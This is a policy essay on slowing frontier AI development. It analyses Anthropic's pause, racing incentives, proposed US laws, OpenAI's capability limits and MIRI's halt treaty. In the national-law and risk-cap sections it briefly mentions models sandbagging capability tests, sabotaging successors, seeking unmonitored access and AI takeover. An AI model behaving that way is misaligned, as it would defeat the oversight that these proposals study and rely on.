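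Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. A company three months ahead of a rival would lose almost half its lead by stopping completely for six weeks. The length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, so the same stop would forgo an increase of about 27 percent. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks in 2025. These figures overstate the loss, because Anthropic delayed only pretraining.

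### What outsiders could check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. Anthropic is the source for both the plan and the delay, and it will decide for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. It still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on schedule, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

A partial reply is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company wrote that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for over a month to guard against theft of its weights. This is probably the same delay. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk,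 Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

A prospectus is still weak evidence of a pause. The cover of this one carries the usual warning that no regulator has judged its accuracy. Securities law is also poorly suited to enforcing a pause because it protects investors. They sue when a false statement loses them money, and a company that secretly trained a better model sooner might well make them richer.

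In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, answered that someone would blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. That is a fair answer to the worry that Anthropic was lying, but it does not help much with Archimedes' question, because employees would have nothing to report if the break in pretraining was already scheduled.

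The stock market reaction is also inconclusive. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the essay, but this may not mean investors thought the delay would cost little, because funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares that same day.

### The race between two companies

Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that some analysts think no leading laboratory would slow down if that gave rivals an advantage. Anthropic would risk losing revenue to rivals if it slowed down. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the last quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old.

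A small game with illustrative numbers makes the analysts' argument precise. Two equal companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each can pause or continue. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing.

- If both continue, each wins half the time and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40.
- If both pause, the risk falls to 5 percent and each can expect 47.5.
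- If one pauses alone, the risk is 15 percent. The company that paused wins 20 percent of the time and can expect 17. Its rival wins 80 percent of the time and can expect 68.

| One company's expected payoff | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 47.5 | 17 |
| It continues | 68 | 40 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, the company gets 68 by continuing and 47.5 by pausing. If the rival continues, it gets 40 by continuing and 17 by pausing. Both companies therefore continue and get 40 each, although each would get 47.5 if both paused.

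A promise to pause does not change this unless breaking it carries a penalty. If both companies have agreed to pause, a company that trusts its rival to do so gains 68 − 47.5 = 20.5 by cheating. To deter it, the penalty times the chance of detection must exceed 20.5. The penalty must therefore be above 41 if the chance of detection is 50%, and above 205, more than twice the prize, if the chance is 10%. A company that expects its rival to cheat gains 40 − 17 = 23 by continuing, so the penalty times the chance of detection would have to exceed 23.

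### When the dilemma disappears

In the game, a catastrophe is no worse for a company than losing the race, which is a strange assumption because a catastrophe might kill everybody. Suppose instead that each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of *C*. A company that cheats while its rival pauses then gains 20.5 but raises the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, so cheating stops being worthwhile once *C* is above 205. Above 460, a company does best to pause even if its rival continues. If *C* is between 205 and 460, each company does best to pause only if the other does.

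A company's choice also depends on how much risk it would create by continuing alone. If that risk were above about 41 percent instead of 15 percent, the company's expected payoff from continuing would fall below 47.5, and it would prefer to join the pause.

A pause is also easier to sustain if it barely reduces the company's chance of winning. A company gains from pausing alone if it keeps at least 94 percent of the chance it would have if both continued (0.80 divided by 0.85). An equal competitor therefore gains if its chance drops from 50 percent to a little over 47, but not if it drops to 20. This gives some support to Anthropic's revised policy, because a company far ahead can stop for a few weeks and still be nearly as likely to win. It also shows how little the policy commits Anthropic to in a race where the leaders are a few months apart.

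The short pauses of 2026 are therefore compatible with the game. Some also served the company's own interests. A delay to protect model weights is partly a competitive measure, because a developer whose weights are stolen loses its lead anyway. We can't tell from these pauses whether OpenAI or Anthropic would accept one that made it lose first place.

Repetition can also discourage cheating. If the companies play a round with each new generation of models, a company that cheats gains 20.5 once, then loses 7.5 in each later round in which neither side pauses. Cheating becomes a net loss if at least three such rounds are likely to follow. This works only if the other company notices the cheating, and it fails near the end of the race. Another LessWrong commenter, Afterimage, similarly argued that Amodei would not throw away Anthropic's reputation by faking a pause, except perhaps in the last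 few months before superintelligence.

Safety is a better argument for continuing than a wish to win. RogerDearnaley, commenting on the same post, supposes that things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 percent if someone else does. On those numbers, stopping alone would raise the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent, so a company that cared only about safety would continue. But any company can believe that it is safer than its rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic each believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong, yet both race for the sake of safety.

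Anthropic's answer is what Amodei calls a Race to the Top, in which good practices at one company attract recruits and customers and push the others to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race to superintelligence, and that the benefit isn't worth this if even the best company's standards are far too low. Practices spread this way when they do little harm to a company's competitive position or are popular with staff. In the game, a long pause meets neither condition. Mowshowitz had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would do the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay goes somewhat further than he expected.

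### Agreements between companies

Companies could instead agree to pause together, but that would expose them to American antitrust suits like the one already filed against four AI companies. A good motive may not protect them, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for engineers' agreement not to compete on price.

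In the game, each company gains only 7.5 from a joint pause compared with a race. If the expected cost of lawsuits is higher than that, both companies do worse under the agreement than in a race, even if neither cheats. A clear legal exemption for safety agreements would remove this cost, but the companies would still need a penalty for cheating.

Companies run less legal risk if each announces its own policy. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier laboratory to commit to the same. The statement set no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, as Tech Trenches notes, so a rival could endorse it without changing its plans.

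President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The government's involvement may make the accord look less like a private cartel, but a president's signature does not by itself exempt anyone from antitrust law.

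The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor with real access could raise the chance of catching a company that breaks its word. But deterrence is that chance multiplied by the penalty, and the accord provides no penalty beyond embarrassment. Amodei wrote in November that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law", as quoted by UA.News.

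## A slowdown imposed by one country's law

A national law can impose the penalty that voluntary agreements between companies lack. If Congress makes every American developer slow down at once, no American company loses ground to another by complying. But the law does not bind developers in China, so it works only while they are far enough behind. It also needs auditors who can tell whether a company is complying.

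*How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for such a law. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*, published it in August 2026, a week after the AI company employees' open letter. The group calls its ideas tentative and suggests that the government start with the simplest option and move towards those that need more preparation.

### All compute for customers

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and leave any spare compute idle. Companies would keep earning revenue but have no compute available for training.

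An auditor would check that the customers are real and that their requests account for all the computing. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might suffice, though the AI Futures Project would prefer auditors with access to the company's internal systems. A company could get around the pause by generating large amounts of training data beforehand, and its staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run models during the pause. Both would add to the overhang, which is one reason to use this option only until the government can let training resume under other rules.

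### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

Under the second option, a company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The government would measure the capabilities of every frontier model, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

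A company could get around the customer share by selling compute to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and auditors would have to check for both.

Auditors would check that the company publishes the code and results from the compute set aside for safety research, with approved exceptions for secrets such as a model's architecture. They would struggle to judge directly whether the work is safety or capabilities research, because much of it is both. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for the work alone, but its competitors could use the published results. The exceptions are the weak point, because a company that can withhold a lot can hide capabilities research, while one that can withhold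 very little will keep its best methods out of the safety experiments, making the results less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a share of about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

A company could also train a model to do badly on tests of AI research ability, so that the government would see no need to tighten the shares. Auditors might catch this by training the model further on research tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance.

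A fixed limit on the share of compute used for capabilities becomes less effective as companies buy more chips. Suppose a company now uses half its compute on capabilities and must cut that to 5 percent. Once its total compute has grown tenfold, it can use as much on capabilities as it does today. If its compute doubles every year, that takes about 3.3 years. The AI Futures Project is concerned instead that a constant share gains most of its time early, while models are still fairly weak. Time is worth more later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research.

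### Research done only with older models

Under the third option, companies could train and sell new models, but could use a model in their own AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. A new model could not immediately help to build its successor, or sabotage it. The rule would slow progress only a little if AI does not speed up research much, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will happen could accept it. If they are wrong, it would slow progress a great deal. The AI Futures Project recommends either this rule or the minimum shares, not both.

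An auditor would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was helping with AI research. If the law exempts safety research and testing, a company could call other work safety research or testing. It could also keep improving an old model and argue that the model's training had finished long ago, so the law would have to reset the completion date after any substantial further training.

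Amodei wants a law with a shorter wait for models with "significantly greater capabilities". The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially, according to the proposal as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

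If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, these waits put researchers behind the newest model by the following amounts:

| Rule | Wait after training | Task length of the newest model, compared with one just old enough to use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | 1.08 times |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 days | 1.4 times |
| Amodei's proposed law | 90 days | 1.7 times |
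| AI Futures Project | 9 months | 4.8 times |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the shorter waits in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

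Häggström, a mathematician, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation. If an AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, a 14-day wait for each generation would delay it by 84 days. This assumes that development stops completely during each wait, so it probably overstates the benefit. He compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

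A short wait still has some value. OpenAI took a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Barring a new model from working on its successor for two weeks would give a company time to notice a similar problem, if it looked for one.

### A cap on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project's ideal is for the government to regulate the risk itself. Several outside organisations, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given future period will lead to an irreversible takeover by AI. The government would average these estimates, weighting the organisations the same way for every company, and require the average to stay below a cap, such as 1 percent a month.

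A company could then go faster whenever it made a convincing case that doing so was safe. It would also have a reason to choose a safer algorithm that needs ten times as much compute, or to withdraw a model caught trying to make its successor loyal to itself. The other three options do not directly reward either choice.

If three companies each run a 1 percent risk of a takeover every month, the most the cap allows, and their risks are independent, the total risk over 17 months is about 40 percent. The chance of getting through one month without a takeover is 0.99³, or about 97 percent, and the chance of getting through 17 months is 0.99⁵¹, or about 60 percent. The AI Futures Project's illustrative estimate of the risk at full speed is 75 percent over 18 months, which works out to about 2.5 percent per company per month.

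All these inputs are judgments. Nobody has measured the monthly risk, and the AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. According to Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of disaster at full speed at 50 percent. The total risk also depends on whether the three companies would fail independently. If they all used the same flawed safety method and would fail together or not at all, the total risk over 17 months would be only 16 percent.

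The calculation also assumes that the cap does not lengthen the dangerous period, although the law is meant to do so. At 1 percent per company per month, a period of 30 months carries a total risk of about 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, the government would have to lower the cap to about 0.57 percent. A company that halves its monthly risk by taking twice as long has not made anyone safer, so the law should limit the risk of the whole transition and not just of each month.

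Even the AI Futures Project calls its threshold, a risk of one percent a month, enormously high. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project's threshold allows about 14,000 times as much risk per hour, and of a far worse outcome.

The assessors would examine, among other things, the company's plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. They would also judge whether managers would follow those plans. A company can game this system without hiding anything by pressing the assessors to see its models as less risky, and nobody can prove that the resulting estimate is biased. A government could also use the assessors' discretion to punish a company it dislikes. Cheating on compute shares is easier to expose,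 because a company either kept to its share or did not.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI's November statement on superintelligence also proposed common standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system with good intentions could slip out of human control if people could not understand it.

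Before a model crossed each capability threshold, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first threshold would concern monitoring, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the plan to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

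To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score is better.

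Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that developers divide text into pieces differently. Suppose one laboratory divides a passage into 100 pieces and another divides it into 200. If their models give the whole passage the same probability and the first model scores 16, the second scores 4, even though both predict the passage equally well.

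Perplexity also does not measure gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay below a threshold while its models became much more useful for AI research. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot verify. A regulator would need its own private test text and a score that does not depend on how a laboratory divides the text into tokens. Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" and said that the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A national law would also have to provide the enforcement that OpenAI's statement lacks.

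### The lead over China

A domestic slowdown can last only as long as the country's lead allows. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. The second figure is larger because Chinese companies use American discoveries and train their own models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. If American progress stopped, they would have less to copy.

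In a simple model, the time Chinese developers need to catch up depends on their speed during the slowdown. If American developers stop with a six-month lead, Chinese developers working at half the normal American speed would catch up in 12 months, which agrees with the AI Futures Project's estimate.

| Chinese speed | Months to catch up if US stops | Months if US goes at quarter speed | Months if US goes at half speed |
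|---|---|---|---|
| Same as normal US speed | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Three quarters | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Half | 12 | 24 | Never |

If Chinese developers don't depend on anyone else, the United States can delay its own progress by a total of six months before they catch up, however it divides up the slowdown. For example, eight months at quarter speed produce two months of normal progress, a delay of six months. If Chinese developers progress at only half speed, the United States can delay its progress by 12 months if it stops, or by 18 if it continues at quarter speed. The real difference would be smaller, because American developers who keep making progress give their rivals more to copy.

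On the figures given earlier, the United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China, so Chinese developers would plausibly be slower on their own. But the one-year estimate is a judgment, and the case for a slowdown lasting more than a few months depends heavily on it.

The lead might also be worth very little if China can steal the models. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government, so China might obtain superhuman AI right after an American company builds it. Slowing development while improving security could therefore leave the United States further ahead when it matters most. Christiano warned in the same podcast that if a company built a very powerful system and only then held it back, there was a good chance that somebody would steal it or the methods behind it. A slowdown should therefore start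 before such a system exists, and the company should use the time to secure its computers.

Under the rule about older models, a company could sell its newest model to the public months before its own researchers could use it. A foreign laboratory with an account could use the model for AI research straight away, because American law would not bind the laboratory. Amodei's shorter wait has the same flaw whenever a company releases a model before the wait is over. To avoid this, developers would have to identify foreign laboratories among their customers and turn them away.

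According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. The AI Futures Project adds that China might slow down as well, since it also wants AI to be safe, and that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. The option to speed up again gives every American company a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, so a law should let somebody with nothing to gain from a restart decide whether China is that close.

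### Whether a slowdown is worth its costs

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a report on the employees' letter in August 2026. It found some support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved the result by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar amount of time. The institute was less sure that automation would speed up progress or cause serious harm. Anthropic's tests suggested that progress had sped up with its Mythos models, but the independent research group Epoch AI had seen no recent acceleration. If data or compute ran short, even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

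METR has more recently estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in a year, which weakens this doubt, though the estimate concerns only one company. A slowdown could still delay new medicines and economic growth. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, especially if the government regulates badly.

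Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argue that the government should not wait, because frightened politicians may turn to cruder measures, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres, if something goes badly wrong. They want the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If companies did such research, the government would encourage them to move people and compute to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing models. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

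Meanwhile, they recommend only measures that meet five criteria:

- The measure targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated research proves harmless.
- It does not systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
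- It does not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The AI Futures Project's options meet these criteria unevenly. Requiring companies to serve customers helps spread existing AI. The rule about older models has little downside if the danger turns out to be small. A risk cap targets serious harm most directly, but it gives the regulator the most discretion, which it could misuse. All four options have difficulty meeting the fourth criterion because a national law holds back the country that passes it.

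The Institute for Progress therefore focuses on preparation. Its 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, as well as research on verification, better protection of model weights and tighter controls on chip exports. One reader of Fist and Khan's post objected that trying to extend the American lead conflicts with slowing the frontier. The objection applies to the report's recommendations for more electricity and data centres, which would speed up American developers, but not to export controls and better security, which hold back the United States' competitors without speeding up American developers.

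### Where federal law stands

Congress was considering two AI bills in August 2026. The provisions that Fist and colleagues describe would make companies report more but would not make them slow down. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would also cover internal models, including any that had shown, unprompted, that they could materially speed up AI research. A regulator enforcing any of the AI Futures Project's options would need this kind of information.

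Amodei went further in his essay, but he presented it as an early outline for legislation. Besides the waiting period, he wants the law either to limit the compute companies use to improve capabilities or to forbid them to train and deploy models above certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. He prefers the thresholds, which an agency would set, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

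He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The first point is contentious. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise its provisions on overriding state law. UA.News also reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic the year before of using fear to win regulation in its own favour. A waiting period would be an odd way to do that, because it applies to models that advance the frontier, so the leading company would have to wait while one catching up might not.

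The AI Futures Project believes that the government could order a slowdown today with little preparation, though some versions may need an act of Congress. President Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down. The AI Futures Project is confident that an aggressive slowdown would be worthwhile by the time a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. In August, its members' median estimates for when this would happen ranged from 2027 to 2030. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes their newer forecasts as a move towards shorter timelines. Congress may therefore have little time to write a law and train the auditors. The AI Futures Project recommends testing a rule now that reserves 5 to 20 percent of compute for safety research, so that auditors gain some experience before they have to enforce a real slowdown.

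## A treaty that halts frontier development

A national slowdown can last only until foreign developers catch up, but a treaty that binds them too could last much longer. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the case for a halt in May 2025 and published the detailed text of one such treaty that November.

### Four trajectories and four harms

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

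- Off switch and halt: countries jointly build the capacity to stop dangerous AI development, and later use it.
- US national project: the American government races to build superintelligence first and to control AI development worldwide.
- Light touch: governments leave most decisions to the companies, much as they do now.
- Threat of sabotage: countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to attack them.

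They rate each trajectory by its risk of four harms. Loss of control means AI systems take power from humanity in pursuit of their own goals, which would probably end in extinction. Misuse includes terrorists building biological weapons with AI's help. War means a conflict between great powers over AI. Lock-in means harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

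| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher reject the national project because it means racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to steer it, and because it gives other countries a reason to attack. MIRI's *Summary* of the report adds that even an American victory would not last, because the AI systems would end up with the power. If governments regulated AI lightly, companies would probably publish very capable open models, which is dangerous because biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against. Barnett and Scher also doubt that governments would stay uninvolved once AI mattered to their armed forces.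 Threats of sabotage could start a war, and they work only while countries can monitor and disrupt each other's projects.

The halt rates at least as well as every alternative in every column of the table, even if we ignore loss of control. This is a reason to be suspicious of the table. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" and "slow AI benefits" as drawbacks of a halt, but neither affects its ratings. A government choosing a trajectory would also need to know what happens if it tries for a halt and fails.

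### Having an off switch and using it

Barnett and Scher claim that humanity should be able to halt AI development and that it should eventually do so. People can accept one of these claims without the other.

Building an off switch in advance makes sense only if there is a real chance that governments will one day want to stop, the infrastructure would take too long to build in an emergency, and it is worth its cost. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance that it will want a halt within ten years, values a successful halt in that case at $10 trillion, and expects the off switch to work half the time. It should then be willing to contribute up to $500 billion, even if it sees no reason for a halt today.

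The case for using the off switch also depends on believing that superintelligence built soon would probably be catastrophic, that developers won't solve the problem in time without a halt, and that a halt would last long enough for somebody to solve it. Many people who accept the case for having an off switch will reject at least one of these claims.

MIRI is too optimistic in thinking the off switch should be uncontroversial. Governments would have to track chips and admit foreign inspectors long before any halt. People who oppose a halt also have a reason to oppose the off switch, since it makes a halt more likely.

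*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) divides the ability to halt such activities into three capacities: restricting training, restricting inference, and restricting post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Limits on training may be enough before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Afterwards, governments would also have to control who runs the model and stop its weights from spreading.

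Of the 35 technical measures that Barnett and colleagues assess, 15 face no technological obstacle, 12 need significant work, and 8 have no working prototype. Governments could already track chip shipments, inspect data centres and set compute thresholds, but they could not yet rely on chips that securely report their location or enforce limits on their use. An off switch built today would therefore either need inspectors on site or have to power down many chips that people were using harmlessly.

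### What the draft agreement would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the full text of a fifteen-article treaty. They describe its numbers as best guesses.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. Other countries could join the treaty, but the council could amend it without their consent. Countries that stayed out would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound by the treaty without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

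The limits on training depend on compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Many existing models used more training compute than the ban would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous and because methods will improve before any treaty takes effect.

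Countries would have 120 days to register every chip cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a monitored facility. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. A cluster at the limit needs about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so people with small unregistered clusters could do little harm.

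A larger hidden cluster is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors and intelligence agencies could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and could probably find 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days. But if dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP, those chips would need 32 years. The treaty can therefore work despite some cheating if dangerous systems need far more compute than the limit allows.

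People could keep using existing AI models, and factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. Developers could also build specialised systems for medicine, drug discovery, climate modelling or robotics. The technical body could let some specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, exceed the training limit.

The halt would have no fixed end. Possible conditions for lifting it include several years of success in alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Unlike the 2025 statement on superintelligence, the treaty makes somebody responsible for deciding when to lift the halt. But the council needs consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other thought it safe to lift.

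### What happens after a breach

A country that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. The council can then call for sanctions or order an inspection at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. As a last resort, the treaty authorises "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, and they may target countries that never signed. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

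This procedure is much stronger against small countries than against China and the United States, the two that matter most. Inspections need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still use its own intelligence agencies and take Protective Actions without asking the council first. The treaty's final safeguard against cheating by either country is therefore the threat of an attack by the other, and both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to see how Barnett and Scher could rate the risk of war under such a treaty as low unless the threat alone would prevent cheating.

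A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A country leaving to build superintelligence is unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options that the draft leaves out, such as letting the United States and China each install kill switches in the other's clusters. As drafted, the treaty could survive losing a minor member but probably not the United States or China.

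### How long a compute limit lasts

Algorithmic progress steadily reduces the compute that a dangerous system needs. If the need starts at *G* times the permitted compute and falls by a factor of *a* every year, it reaches the limit after

*t* = ln(*G*) / ln(*a*) years.

Suppose training a model with dangerous capabilities takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, 1,000 times the treaty's limit. If the compute required falls to a third of its previous level each year, a training run within the limit could produce such a model after about 6.3 years (ln(1000)/ln(3)).

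An error in *G* has a limited effect on the result. If dangerous capability takes a third of the assumed compute, the limit lasts one year less. The result is more sensitive to *a*, and estimates of *a* differ widely.

Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study, so the two sources may not be independent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a similar figure based on inference prices. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it found that the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.22 a year, with an uncertainty range from 1.54 to 6.75. Training costs may not fall at the same rate.

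Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models directly and finds that the training compute needed falls by 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable. A December 2025 post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do, might be as fast as 60 times a year. This rate may exaggerate the danger during a halt, because nobody would yet have built a dangerous model to copy.

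| Source of estimate | Yearly factor *a* | Years until a 1,000-fold gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2 | 10 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | 6.3 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6 | 3.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 | 3 |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, catch-up progress | 60 | 1.7 |

All of these periods are much shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt may need. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. To keep pace with a factor of 3, it would have to cut the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 H100s to less than one within about two and a half years.

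Hidden clusters also become more dangerous. If the compute needed to train a system falls by a factor of 3 each year, one that once took 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ after four years. The 1,000 hidden chips could then train it in about five months instead of 32 years.

The formula assumes smooth progress, but a single discovery can shorten the time by years. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would cut the 6.3 years by almost two.

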